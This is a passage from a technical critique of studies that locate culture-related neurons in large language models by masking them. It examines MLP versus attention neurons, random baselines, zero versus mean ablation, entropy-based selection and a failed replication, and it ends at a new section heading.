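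Llama is the clearest exception to the claim that the damage is specific to culture. Masking the selected neurons lowered its accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 76.7% to 52.0%, while random masking lowered it only to 72.8%. On QNLI, its accuracy fell from 64.4% to 48.6%, which is no better than guessing. Random masking also lowered QNLI accuracy to 55.8%, with a standard deviation of six points, so the choice of neurons explains only part of that fall. The model could still read a short passage and pick the right option, scoring 96% on the CountryRC test problems, but it had lost much of its general knowledge along with its cultural knowledge. The Llama results therefore give little reason to think that the selected neurons are specific to culture rather than involved in recall in general.

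Llama's results also show that MRPC is not a very sensitive control. Even in this model, MRPC accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 69.4%, and random masking accounts for most of that drop. A stable MRPC score in another model is therefore weak evidence that masking did no general harm.

WorldValuesBench is the exception among the cultural benchmarks. Scores rose from 65.0% to 66.5% in phi-4 and from 58.0% to 59.2% in Falcon3-10B-Instruct, although random masking lowered both. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the effect of masking extends from cultural knowledge to cultural values, but this holds in only four of the six models. The scoring may partly explain the gains, because a model that shifts its answers to the middle of the scale is never completely wrong and could gain points without any better knowledge of people's values. Unmasked Falcon also scores only about eight points above random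 answers, so a rise of 1.2 points looks large relative to that margin.

A similar shift in how the model answers could explain why Qwen3-14B's accuracy on QNLI rose from 71.3% to 76.2%. Random masking left it at 71.5%. QNLI has only two possible answers, so a model that favours one too heavily can improve when masking pushes it towards the other. Small falls in QNLI accuracy are hard to interpret because masking can change it by several points in either direction.

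### How reliable the differences are

Yamamoto and colleagues tested whether masking the culture-general neurons lowered scores more than masking random ones, by resampling the results 2,000 times. They ran the test twice, once against the average of the ten random sets and once against a single set drawn from the ten. They counted a fall in score as significant only if both tests gave a probability below 5%.

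By this standard, masking significantly lowered scores on BLEnD in all six models, on CulturalBench and NormAd in five each, and on WorldValuesBench in three. However, it also significantly lowered scores on CommonsenseQA in five models, so the case for a specifically cultural effect depends on the size of the losses. No fall on QNLI was significant, and the only significant fall on MRPC was 1.2 points, in Qwen3-14B.

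Gemma-3-27b-it is the model with no significant fall on CulturalBench, even though masking lowered its accuracy from 81.3% to 69.8%. This is because accuracy varied widely across the random sets, averaging 78.3% with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 0.3 in the smaller gemma model. The 27b model's standard deviations were also high on WorldValuesBench (7.0), CommonsenseQA (6.7) and QNLI (9.9).

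A single low-scoring set would explain these figures. If nine of the ten sets score $x$ and one scores $y$, the mean is $x - (x-y)/10$ and the standard deviation is $0.3\,(x-y)$. For CulturalBench, a standard deviation of 7.1 implies a gap of about 24 points, with nine sets at about 81% and the other at about 57%. The same calculation for CommonsenseQA and QNLI also gives nine sets within a point of the unmasked model's score and one a little under 60%. Perhaps that set happened to include a few neurons that the model can hardly work without.

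If so, the test could not have reached significance on any benchmark where the bad set did more harm than the culture-general neurons. A single set drawn from the ten would be the bad one about 10% of the time, so the probability could not fall below 5%. The lack of significance on CulturalBench would then reflect one unlucky set rather than a weak effect of the culture-general neurons. More generally, switching off about 0.8% of a model's candidate neurons is usually harmless, but not always.

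### What happens at higher thresholds

The runs with higher thresholds in gemma-3-12b-it also covered the other benchmarks. Yamamoto and colleagues raised one threshold at a time and kept the other fixed:

| MLP share | Attention share | Neurons | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 64.2% | 78.1% | 79.7% | 75.4% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 8,087 | 37.9% | 62.0% | 75.1% | 72.8% |
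| 2% | 0.2% | 15,426 | 36.4% | 57.5% | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| 3% | 0.2% | 22,770 | 35.3% | 55.5% | 69.2% | 65.2% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 8,868 | 37.8% | 61.8% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 9,652 | 37.5% | 61.0% | 74.9% | 73.4% |

MRPC scores stayed between 78% and 79.2% throughout, and WorldValuesBench scores between 58% and 60.5% in all the masked versions. The table omits NormAd because its unmasked score was 55.4% in these runs but 58.5% in Yamamoto and colleagues' main results and conference poster.

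Raising the MLP share from 1% to 3% nearly triples the number of masked neurons but lowers BLEnD accuracy by only another 2.6 points. Accuracy falls by another 6.5 points on CulturalBench, 5.9 on CommonsenseQA and 7.5 on QNLI, so masking the extra MLP neurons harms the control tasks about as much as CulturalBench. At 1%, the model loses 30% of its above-chance accuracy on CulturalBench and 10% on QNLI. At 3%, it loses 42% and 40%, so the mask no longer separates cultural recall from reading.

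MLP masking therefore spares QNLI only when the mask is small. The BLEnD score may fall so little after the first 1% is masked partly because it is by then 37.9%, only 13 points above guessing.

Tripling the attention share lowers CulturalBench by only one point and raises QNLI by 0.6. But the top MLP neurons are already masked in these runs, so also masking an attention neuron that works by passing information to one of them would have no further effect. The small change therefore doesn't mean that these attention neurons do nothing in the intact model.

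### Short answers in 13 languages

All the tests so far were in English and had a fixed set of answers. To see whether the effect depends on the format or the language, Yamamoto and colleagues used BLEnD's short-answer questions in the three test categories. They asked about each of the 16 countries and regions in its own language, 13 languages in total. A response counted as correct if it contained any of the annotators' answers, after processing to match different forms of the same word.

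| Model | Unmasked | Culture-general neurons masked | Random neurons masked | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 51.1% | 42.8% | 49.1% | 16% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 57.7% | 47.0% | 56.3% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.7% | 36.0% | 46.3% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.9% | 20.6% | 39.4% | 53% |
| phi-4 | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.8% | 25% |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 28.4% | 23.4% | 26.9% | 17% |

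Accuracy fell in every model, and by more than under random masking. It fell across cultures, not just in a few. The neurons must therefore matter for more than choosing among English options.

But the losses on short-answer questions are much smaller than on the multiple-choice test. Masking removes 16% of gemma-3-12b-it's accuracy on short answers and 67% of its above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions. These figures are roughly comparable because guessing almost never produces a correct short answer. If the masked neurons held the facts themselves, the model would probably lose about as many facts in either format.

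Part of the gap may come from how the short answers were scored. A response could run to 512 tokens, and one that named several common snacks would count as correct if any of them matched. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options come from other countries, so an answer that is common worldwide is often wrong. A masked model that had lost the finer differences between countries would therefore do badly on multiple choice but could still get many short answers right. Some of the selected neurons may instead help the model compare options or work in English, since the pipeline selected them on English multiple-choice questions. The short-answer results don't separate these explanations, because the format, language and scoring all changed at once.

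Question format makes a large difference even without neuron masking. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave three models 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as what a host should do with a wrapped present. The models either chose between two behaviours or gave advice freely, and two other language models judged whether the advice fitted the country's documented norm. When the prompt named the country, Gemma-3-12B chose the right behaviour 83.7% of the time but gave fitting advice only 63.2% of the time. When the prompt left the country out, it still chose correctly 77.8% of the time but gave fitting advice only 40.4% of the time.

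Naming the country thus added about six points to Gemma's choices and 23 to its advice. In those situations, free answers depended more on what the model knew about the country than choices did. On BLEnD, however, masking harmed choices more than free answers. The options probably explain the difference. A model can often pick the documented behaviour from a pair without knowing the country, but BLEnD's options are mostly things that are normal somewhere, so the model needs to know the particular country to tell them apart. The 67% loss is therefore best read as a loss of the ability to distinguish one country's habits from another's, which is narrower than knowing what people there eat or celebrate.

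## What the comparison of MLP and attention neurons can and cannot show

In gemma-3-12b-it, masking the top-ranked MLP neurons lowered cultural scores more than masking the top-ranked attention neurons. That alone doesn't show that the MLP modules store the knowledge. The two masks would have to be comparable in strength, and the drop in scores would have to come from lost recall rather than other damage. Even then, the masked neurons might only trigger recall of knowledge stored in other weights.

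### Unequal numbers

Yamamoto and colleagues compared the masks at equal percentages. At 1%, the MLP mask covers 7,373 gate neurons, almost twice the 3,932 neurons in the attention mask. An MLP mask with the same number of neurons as the 1% attention mask would cover only 0.53% of gate neurons.

The difference in the number of neurons masked probably doesn't explain the gap between MLP and attention, because masking 8,087 random neurons lowered the BLEnD score by less than one point. Raising the share of MLP neurons masked from 1% to 3% lowered the score by only another 2.6 points, so most of the damage comes from neurons near the top of the ranking. Masking half as many MLP neurons would probably still do much of the harm, although that depends on how steeply accuracy falls before the share reaches 1%.

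The random sets are an imperfect baseline. They matched the culture-general neurons in number, but Yamamoto and colleagues do not report matching them by module or layer. About 91% of the culture-general neurons are gate neurons, compared with about 65% in a uniform draw. The MLP modules of seven layers (7 and 9 to 14) contain 48% of the culture-general neurons, whereas a uniform draw would be spread over all 48 layers. If those seven layers are unusually fragile, masking even arbitrary neurons there would do more harm than masking neurons drawn from the whole model.

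### What one masked neuron removes

Masking a gate neuron removes the term $\text{SiLU}(g_k)\,u_k\,v_k$ from the module's output, and with it a whole value vector. It makes no difference whether the zero goes in before or after the SiLU function, since $\text{SiLU}(0) = 0$. (Gemma models use a similar function, GELU, which also gives zero at zero.)

The location does affect the attribution score. Yamamoto and colleagues define a gate neuron as the product of the module's input and a row of the gate matrix, which is its value before SiLU. The score then estimates the change in SiLU's output as $g\,\text{SiLU}'(g)$. At $g = 4$ this gives 4.21, close to the true change of 3.93. At $g = -4$ it gives 0.21, although the true change is −0.07, so the score can have the wrong sign for strongly negative gates. Such errors would put some useless neurons into the MLP mask, which should weaken it.

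A query neuron does much less. In gemma-3-12b-it, each query and key vector has 256 entries. Leaving aside scaling and position encoding, the match between positions $i$ and $p$ is

$$q_i \cdot k_p = \sum_{d=1}^{256} q_{i,d}\, k_{p,d}$$

Zeroing query neuron $d$ removes one of the 256 terms. The softmax depends only on differences between matches, so if $k_{p,d}$ is the same at every position, the attention weights do not change.

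Value neurons are more like gate neurons than query and key neurons are. Each one scales a fixed column of the output matrix $W_O$, so zeroing it removes a whole vector from the head's output or, in this model, from the outputs of two heads. But value neurons make up only a quarter of the attention neurons, and the pipeline ranks them with query and key neurons. Comparing gate neurons with value neurons alone would be fairer.

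For every neuron, the score in the pooled ranking estimates how far the probability of the right answer would fall if it were masked, so a weak kind of neuron shouldn't reach the top just because of its type. But ranking neurons individually favours modules whose effect is concentrated in a few strong neurons. Suppose one module raises the probability through ten neurons that add 0.01 each, and another through 100 neurons that add 0.001 each. Both add 0.1 in total, but masking the top ten neurons of each removes 0.1 from the first and 0.01 from the second.

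Masking whole heads can give very different results. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) switched off attention heads while models completed simple facts such as the capital of France. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, switching off one key-value head in the first layer reduced accuracy from about 60% to 1.7%. That head has 128 value neurons, about 0.2% of the model's attention neurons when counted as for gemma. An attention mask of that size can therefore nearly eliminate factual recall if all its neurons belong to one head.

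This doesn't show that the head stores facts, because the most important head for a reading task (working out who received an object in a sentence) was also in this model's first layer. The first layer probably does something that both tasks need. Still, Venkatesh shows that a small effect from masking scattered attention neurons is weak evidence that attention as a whole matters little.

Neurons may also be too coarse a unit for studying culture. A single neuron can mix cultural knowledge with word cues, which Zou and colleagues attribute to superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. If they are right, masking a neuron in either an MLP or an attention module would remove parts of several features at once.

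### The ratio built into the thresholds

Yamamoto and colleagues report that culture-general neurons are concentrated in MLP modules. The thresholds of 1% for MLP neurons and 0.2% for attention neurons largely guarantee this result. The table below shows the share of MLP neurons before the CountryRC filter, calculated from the neuron counts.

| Model | MLP share of all candidates | MLP share after the thresholds |
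|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12b-it | 65% | 90% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 72% | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70% | 92% |
| phi-4 | 70% | 92% |
| Falcon3-10B-Instruct | 82% | 96% |

In gemma-3-12b-it, the filter removed only 72 neurons, so it could hardly change the MLP share. Whichever neurons it removed, the final share had to be between 90.3% and 91.2%. Applying the same thresholds to meaningless scores would have produced nearly the same share.

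The culture-specific neurons are the best evidence against the objection that a separate MLP threshold produced the distribution. The pipeline finds them by ranking all neurons together and taking the top 0.3%, about 3,391 in gemma-3-12b-it, before filtering. Yamamoto and colleagues still found a similar distribution, with the China-specific neurons mainly in shallow to middle MLP layers.

The strength of this evidence depends on the MLP share of the selected neurons, which the paper shows only in a plot. Since 65% of the candidate neurons are in MLP modules, a random draw of 2,667 neurons (the number for China) would include about 1,740 MLP neurons. An MLP share above roughly 67% would be more than expected by chance, and a share near 90% would be strong evidence of concentration. Even a share that high would only show where the strongest individual neurons are, and the module that contains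 most of them may not be the one that contributes most overall.

The distribution over layers is more informative, because the pipeline ranks the MLP neurons of all layers together. In layer 13 of gemma-3-12b-it, 785 of the 15,360 gate neurons (5.1%) are culture-general, compared with about 1% for the model as a whole. The thresholds do not favour layer 13, so this concentration reflects a real difference in the scores.

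### A case in which attention neurons mattered more

A study of grammar suggests that masking doesn't always make MLP neurons look more important than attention neurons. If it did, we could learn little from the result for culture. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small 12-layer models on English and one of 15 other languages. They tested the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted a model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

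To find grammar neurons, they compared each neuron's activation on the two kinds of sentence and selected the 5% in each module that responded most reliably to the grammatical ones. They then masked these neurons by setting them to zero. Masking the MLP and attention neurons together lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random neurons. Masking the attention neurons alone did slightly more harm than masking the MLP neurons alone, even though there were fewer of them (about 1,380 compared with 1,840).

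The gap widened when Issam and colleagues put a translation of the grammatical sentence, in the model's other language, before the test sentence. The attention neurons became much more important, while the MLP neurons hardly changed in importance. This fits the view that attention modules process information from the context, since the translation added relevant material to the prompt.

The grammar study used much smaller models and an older MLP design than the study on culture, and selected neurons by activation instead of gradient, among other differences, so it can't be used to calibrate the size of the cultural result. But grammar depends on relations between words, so attention should matter more for grammar than for recalling everyday habits. Masking showed this difference, which makes it less likely that the MLP result for culture is purely a product of the method.

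### Compensation by other parts of the model

The effect of masking one set of neurons also depends on which others are already masked. When Yamamoto and colleagues tested their thresholds, raising the attention share did almost no further harm, but the top MLP neurons were already masked in those runs. Their own results for neurons selected with NormAd show how much the order can matter. There are 6,642 neurons that the pipeline selected with NormAd but not with BLEnD. Their effect on BLEnD accuracy in gemma-3-12b-it depends on which neurons are already masked:

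| Already masked | Further loss from masking the 6,642 neurons |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 points |
| The 1,347 neurons selected with both benchmarks | 7.8 points |
| All 8,087 neurons selected with BLEnD | 3.2 points |

The same neurons can thus seem nearly irrelevant or fairly important. The main comparison avoids this problem because Yamamoto and colleagues also masked attention neurons while leaving the MLP neurons active. Even then, masking attention neurons affected cultural scores less than masking MLP neurons did.

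Self-repair is one possible cause of such interactions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) defines it as later components compensating when researchers switch off earlier ones, and cites several studies that observed it in attention layers. If a later layer compensates for a masked neuron, accuracy may barely fall even though the model normally uses that neuron.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is a counterweight that was there all along. They treat an intervention as one point on a scale $\lambda$, which measures the strength and direction of a signal such as the contrast between two possible answers. The response of a later unit $r$ then follows a straight line:

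$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the response that does not vary with the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is the unit's gain, or how strongly it reacts to the signal. In models from the Gemma, Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral families, 68 of 81 later directions followed this law on a task about judging facts.

For example, suppose an MLP module adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and a later module always cancels half of what it receives, so the net contribution is 1. Masking the MLP module removes both the 2 and the later subtraction of 1, so the score falls by only 1. An observer might conclude that the later module had repaired half the damage, although it was following the same rule as before.

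On this account, masking measures a neuron's net effect. It can show that the answer depends on the neuron, but it can understate the neuron's direct contribution. The attribution score also measures a net effect, because the gradient passes through all later modules and so includes their offsetting effects, at least to first order.

Compensation would distort the comparison only if it were stronger for one kind of neuron than the other. The culture-general MLP neurons are mostly in shallow to middle layers, so many later layers could compensate for masking them. Issam and colleagues suggest that masking units in late layers does more harm because the model has no later layers left to compensate. By that reasoning, compensation would make the MLP effect look too small, unless the masked attention neurons are in even earlier layers. Compensation is therefore a poor explanation for the larger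 MLP effect.

### Zero as a replacement value

Setting a neuron to zero may do more than remove information. For example, a query neuron might stay close to 5 whatever the question. Its value then carries no information about Britain or Iran, but zeroing it could still disrupt the head because later layers were trained with a value near 5. Mean ablation avoids this by setting the neuron to its average over many prompts, and resample ablation avoids it by using the neuron's value on a different prompt.

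The attribution score mixes the two effects as well. If $m$ is the neuron's mean, the score splits into

$$\bar{u}\,P'(\bar{u}) = (\bar{u} - m)\,P'(\bar{u}) + m\,P'(\bar{u})$$

Only the first part depends on how this prompt differs from the average. If a neuron's mean is 5, its value on this prompt is 5.2 and the gradient is 0.01, the score is 0.052, and the first part contributes only 0.002 of that. Subtracting the score on prompts without the question should cancel much of the constant part if the gradient is similar in both cases. This gives the pipeline some protection against selecting such neurons, but the masking step has none.

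In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used both zero and mean ablation. In seven models, they masked the 1% of residual-stream dimensions that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. Zeroing these dimensions lowered accuracy by 7.6% on average, compared with 1.7% for random dimensions. Masking the selected dimensions also did more harm than masking random ones under mean ablation, so the finding that they matter doesn't depend on setting them to zero.

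The size of the loss could still depend on the use of zero as the replacement value. Gemma-3-4B had by far the largest loss from zeroing, at 20.9%. The only direct comparison of MLP and attention neurons for culture used a larger Gemma 3 model. If some of the 20.9% loss occurred because zero is an unnatural value, zeroing may also have exaggerated the effects in the larger model. This inference is weak, though, because dimensions of the residual stream may behave differently from neurons inside a module.

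Zero is probably a more natural value for gate neurons than for query and key neurons. A closed or nearly closed gate is normal for an MLP neuron, but nothing in the design of attention makes zero a default value for a query. If so, zeroing would exaggerate attention's importance more than the MLP's, and the true gap between them would be wider than it appears in the curves. Mean or resample ablation of the same neurons would show whether this is right.

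### Culture or recall in general

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the culture-general neurons don't contribute to universal knowledge, but their control tasks can't support a claim that strong. Three of the four test reading, and the fourth, CommonsenseQA, mixes general knowledge with cultural assumptions. None of them tests facts that are the same everywhere, such as the chemical symbol for iron or the number of planets. If masking also removed the model's ability to recall those facts, the neurons would support recall in general, including recall of cultural knowledge.

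The strongest evidence against this possibility is that masking reduced gemma-3-12b-it's accuracy far more on CulturalBench than on CommonsenseQA, although its accuracy on the two was almost the same before masking.

Masking can change a model's answers more easily on one test than on another, even if the model is equally accurate on both. Suppose masking lowers the right option's score by 1 before the model converts scores into probabilities. If the model gave the right option 60% and the only other option 40%, the right option led by only 0.4 in score, so the model now answers wrongly. If the probabilities were 95% and 5%, the lead was 2.9, so the model still answers correctly. A model that is right about British snacks by a narrow margin and about chairs and tables by a wide one would lose more cultural answers, even if the masked neurons helped equally with both. Everyday facts that hold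 in many countries presumably appear more often in the training data, so their margins may well be wider.

The missing control matters less for the choice between MLP and attention modules. The hypothesis is that MLP modules supply out-of-context knowledge of any kind, so masking that removed knowledge of chemistry as well as culture would still support it. The missing control mainly weakens the label "culture neurons", but it also leaves the hypothesis with narrower support, because cultural questions are the only clear test of recall.

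The MLP mask lowered scores on cultural recall but left scores on QNLI, a reading task, level, while the attention mask did lower QNLI. This is the best evidence in the comparison that the two kinds of module contribute differently. Fragility could also partly explain the MLP result, since QNLI may be easier to answer with a damaged model, but if QNLI were simply hard to damage, its scores would have held up under both masks. The evidence would be more convincing if QNLI scores didn't vary so much between random masks.

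### Storing facts or triggering their recall

Even if the masked neurons are essential for recall, they may not contain the facts. Yamamoto and colleagues partly addressed this by testing whether the neurons encode knowledge or act as a general signal that a question is about culture. They reasoned that a general signal would have high scores on most questions, so they plotted the scores of the highest-, middle- and lowest-ranked culture-general neurons in gemma-3-12b-it on each question that the model answered correctly with a probability above 50%.

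The top neuron had a positive score on only 29% of the questions, and the other two had positive scores on between 20% and 30%. The high-scoring questions came from all categories and countries. Even the top Iran-specific neuron had a positive score on just 38% of the questions about Iran. Yamamoto and colleagues took this as evidence that the neurons encode particular cultural concepts.

The top neuron is an odd example of stored knowledge because it is a query neuron in the attention module of layer 15. A query neuron adds no vector of its own to the residual stream and can only change where its head takes information from. It might help the head move "UK" forward, which would be triggering. Or it might help the head pick out "cookie" among the four options, in which case the attention weights could hold some of the link between Britain and cookies. Neither role fits the idea that MLP value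 vectors supply the fact. The other two neurons are gate neurons, in layers 15 and 13, but three examples are weak evidence about a set of 8,087.

The figure of 29% is also hard to interpret. Since the pipeline keeps a neuron's highest score over all token positions, a score that isn't positive means the neuron helped at no position. In a prompt with dozens of tokens, even a neuron whose effects were random in direction would almost always help somewhere. Selectivity alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why 71% of the scores were not positive. Many may have been too small to register, since gradients almost vanish when the model is nearly certain of its answer. In that case, a general signal could also have few positive scores.

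Even a correct measure of selectivity wouldn't distinguish neurons that store cultural knowledge from neurons that trigger its use in later modules. A neuron that responds to British food and activates a later MLP module would help with only some questions, and so would a neuron that stores a fact about British food. The test is evidence against a single trigger for all cultural questions, but not against many narrower ones.

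There is some reason to suspect that the neurons trigger others deeper in the model, because they are in the shallow and middle MLP layers, where Yu and Ananiadou found neurons that do this.

But early layers can store facts too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* cites work showing that models gather information about a named entity in the residual stream before they need it for a prediction. An MLP neuron in layer 13 could add facts about Britain at the token "UK", and attention could later carry the relevant fact to the last position. The neurons' location is therefore compatible with both accounts, and masking alone can't show which is correct.

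### A matched experiment

A better comparison would start by matching the strength of the masks. Researchers could rank gate neurons and value neurons separately, then mask increasing numbers of each. For every mask $S$, they would measure how much it changes the model's final vector on ordinary text that none of the tests use:

$$\text{strength}(S) = \text{average of } \frac{\lVert h^{(L)} - h^{(L)}_S \rVert}{\lVert h^{(L)} \rVert}$$

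Here $h^{(L)}_S$ is the final vector with the mask in place. Researchers could then compare masks that change the model equally, even if the masks cover different numbers of neurons. Query and key neurons would need a separate comparison because they act through the attention weights. The random controls should come from the same layers and modules as the selected neurons.

The tests should include cultural questions, non-cultural facts and reading problems, all in the same format. The researchers could choose items that the unmasked model answers with similar confidence, so that narrow margins don't make one test more fragile than another. The main possibilities predict different results:

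| Explanation | Matched MLP mask | Matched attention mask |
|---|---|---|
| MLP modules supply recalled knowledge in general | Large losses on culture and other facts, small on reading | Larger losses on reading than the MLP mask causes |
| The selected MLP neurons serve cultural knowledge in particular | Large loss on culture only | Smaller loss on culture |
| The original MLP mask was simply stronger | Similar losses to the attention mask | Similar losses to the MLP mask |
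| Cultural questions are simply more fragile | Largest loss on culture | Largest loss on culture |

Each mask should also run alone and in combination with the other. If $D$ is the loss of accuracy, the interaction is

$$I = D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{MLP}} - D_{\text{attention}}$$

If masking the MLP and attention neurons together lowered accuracy by less than the sum of the drops from masking each set alone, that would suggest that the two sets work in sequence, so that masking one already removes much of what the other contributes. A drop larger than the sum would suggest that each set can partly stand in for the other. The masks should be small because accuracy can't fall much below guessing, which would make very low scores hard to interpret.

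Repeating the tests with mean and resample ablation would show how much the results depend on setting neurons to zero. BLEnD's templates suit resampling because they produce the same question for different countries. Researchers could run the model on the question about British snacks while setting the selected neurons to their values from the Iranian version. These values would be realistic for a question about snacks but would not carry the information that the country is the UK. If the answer changed to an Iranian snack, this would show that the neurons carry country-specific information, though they might only trigger recall of knowledge stored elsewhere.

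To test for storage, researchers could mask the selected MLP neurons and record the output of every later MLP module. They would then restore the neurons but hold the later modules at their recorded outputs. If the model again named the right snack, the restored neurons must have supplied the fact without any change in the later modules' outputs. If it didn't, the model needed those outputs to change, as it would if the neurons only triggered recall. Short-answer questions would suit this test better than multiple choice, since the later modules would not have to turn the snack into an answer letter.

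## Other searches for neurons and features tied to culture

The masking results so far concern culture-general neurons, which the pipeline selects for their contribution to questions about all 16 countries and regions in BLEnD. Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons that contribute mainly to questions about one country. Other researchers have looked for culture in different units of language models, using different tests. Most of these searches left out attention neurons, and the researchers disagree about which layers matter.

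### Neurons for a single country

To find culture-specific neurons, the pipeline adds up the attribution scores over one country's questions and ranks MLP and attention neurons together. It then compares the neuron's score for country $c$ with its scores for all 16 countries and regions:

$$z^{(c)} = \frac{s^{(c)} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's 16 scores. The pipeline drops any neuron with a z-score below 0.5, a threshold that Yamamoto and colleagues chose in a preliminary experiment.

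The threshold is lenient. Suppose a neuron has the same positive score for $k$ of the 16 cultures and a score of zero for the rest. Its z-score for each of the $k$ cultures is then

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{16-k}{k}}$$

This gives 3.9 for a neuron that helps with one culture and 0.58 for a neuron that helps equally with 12, so both pass. In gemma-3-12b-it, of the initial 3,391 neurons, between 2,101 (South Korea) and 3,041 (the US) pass all the filters. A "culture-specific" neuron therefore contributes more than usual to one country's questions, but it may contribute as much to several others.

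Yamamoto and colleagues masked these neurons for eight countries in all six models. For each set, they ranked the 16 cultures by how much accuracy they lost on the BLEnD test questions, with 1 for the largest loss. The average ranks over the six models were as follows:

| Neurons masked | Rank of the target country | Most affected other cultures |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.00 | Spain (3.67), Azerbaijan (5.67) |
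| Indonesia | 1.17 | West Java (2.00), Nigeria (7.00) |
| Iran | 3.50 | Indonesia (4.00), Azerbaijan (4.83) |
| Mexico | 1.17 | Spain (3.83), Indonesia (4.00) |
| South Korea | 1.00 | China (4.33), Indonesia (5.33) |
| Spain | 2.00 | UK (3.17), Mexico (4.33) |
| UK | 1.17 | Spain (3.17), USA (5.17) |
| USA | 1.67 | UK (5.67), Indonesia and Mexico (6.33 each) |

The target country always had the best average rank, although Iran's margin was narrow. Yamamoto and colleagues also conclude that related cultures share neurons. For example, masking the Mexico-specific neurons harms answers about Spain.

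Some of this spill-over has nothing to do with relatedness. Spain and Indonesia appear throughout the table, and Spain loses slightly more from masking China's neurons than from masking Mexico's. Questions about Spain and Indonesia may be easy to disrupt. A fairer test compares each culture's rank under a related country's mask with its average rank under the other foreign masks. Spain ranks 3.83 when Mexico's neurons are masked and averages 6.1 under the other six foreign masks. Mexico ranks 4.33 under Spain's mask and averages 8.6 under the others. North Korea ranks 6.50 under South Korea's mask and averages 11.7 under the others. The spill-over between related cultures remains after this correction, and it becomes clearer in the Korean case.

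On CulturalBench, masking a country's neurons also reduced performance most for that country, but on NormAd there was no clear pattern. Yamamoto and colleagues infer that these neurons capture less about etiquette and values. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking the Indonesia-specific neurons lowered BLEnD accuracy for every culture, so those neurons may matter for the task itself.

These sets could include neurons from both MLP and attention modules, but Yamamoto and colleagues did not mask the two groups separately. The losses therefore show that small sets of neurons can matter more for one country than for others, but not which kind of module is responsible.

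### Selection by activation entropy

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, selected neurons by how often they are active instead of by their effect on an answer. Their method, CAPE (Culture Activation Probability Entropy), considers only MLP neurons. It measures the share of tokens on which a neuron has a positive value in texts from each of six cultures, then rescales the six shares so that they add up to one. If $q_m$ is the rescaled share for culture $m$, the neuron's entropy is

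$$H = -\sum_{m=1}^{6} q_m \log q_m$$

A neuron that is equally active for all six cultures has the maximum entropy, about 1.79. A neuron that is active on 30% of the tokens in Danish texts and 2% in each of the other five sets has an entropy of about 0.96. CAPE keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

The texts come from MUREL, a collection of 69 datasets with 85.2 million tokens in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. It includes proverbs, poetry, survey answers and examples of polite or informal speech. Namazifard and Galke turned one survey item into the German sentence "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life).

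A neuron that is active mainly on such German sentences might respond to German culture or just to German words. To separate the two, Namazifard and Galke ran the same entropy search on Wikipedia articles and removed the neurons it found for each language from their set of culture neurons. They called the remaining neurons, on average 56.7% of the set, "pure" culture neurons.

They tested the neurons in four models by masking them (setting them to zero) and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. In Llama-3.1-8b, masking only the pure neurons raised perplexity about 76% as much as masking all the culture neurons. The increase was largest on texts from the matching culture, and masking random neurons had a negligible effect.

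The subtraction may leave many language neurons behind. It removes a neuron only if it also ranks in the most selective 1% on Wikipedia, so a language neuron just outside that cut-off still counts as pure. Encyclopedia articles also differ in style from poems and conversations. A neuron that responds to informal Danish could be inactive on Danish Wikipedia and be misclassified as a neuron for Danish culture. Perplexity doesn't reveal this error, because a model without that neuron would predict informal Danish less well.

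Namazifard and Galke found no pure neurons common to all six cultures and concluded that cultural representations are highly specific. However, the entropy rule almost guarantees this result, since it selects neurons with low entropy and a neuron equally active for all cultures has the highest possible entropy. Their finding therefore doesn't conflict with the existence of culture-general neurons.

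### The attempted replication

Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the CAPE search with the original code in gemma-3-12b-it. It selected 7,373 culture neurons, and about half of them survived the subtraction. The share varied greatly between cultures:

| Culture | Culture neurons | "Pure" culture neurons | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 412 | 60 | 15% |
| German | 477 | 80 | 17% |
| English | 1,059 | 644 | 61% |
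| Persian | 718 | 264 | 37% |
| Russian | 810 | 221 | 27% |
| Chinese | 3,897 | 2,462 | 63% |

Masking the language neurons, or the full set of culture neurons, raised perplexity most on texts in the matching language. Masking the pure neurons had little effect. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the neurons CAPE selects are really language neurons.

Besides measuring perplexity, they tested the masked model on BLEnD, CulturalBench and NormAd. Masking any of the three neuron sets did not change the scores much. One would expect this if the neurons serve particular languages, because all the questions were in English, the language whose perplexity was least affected.

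The replication is inconclusive because Namazifard and Galke used the base model, gemma-3-12b-pt, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. Settings such as the length of the input texts may also have differed. Adding question answering can't explain the discrepancy, since the pure neurons already had little effect on perplexity. At the least, the original result may not carry over to an instruction-tuned version of the same model.

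### Matching the language to the culture

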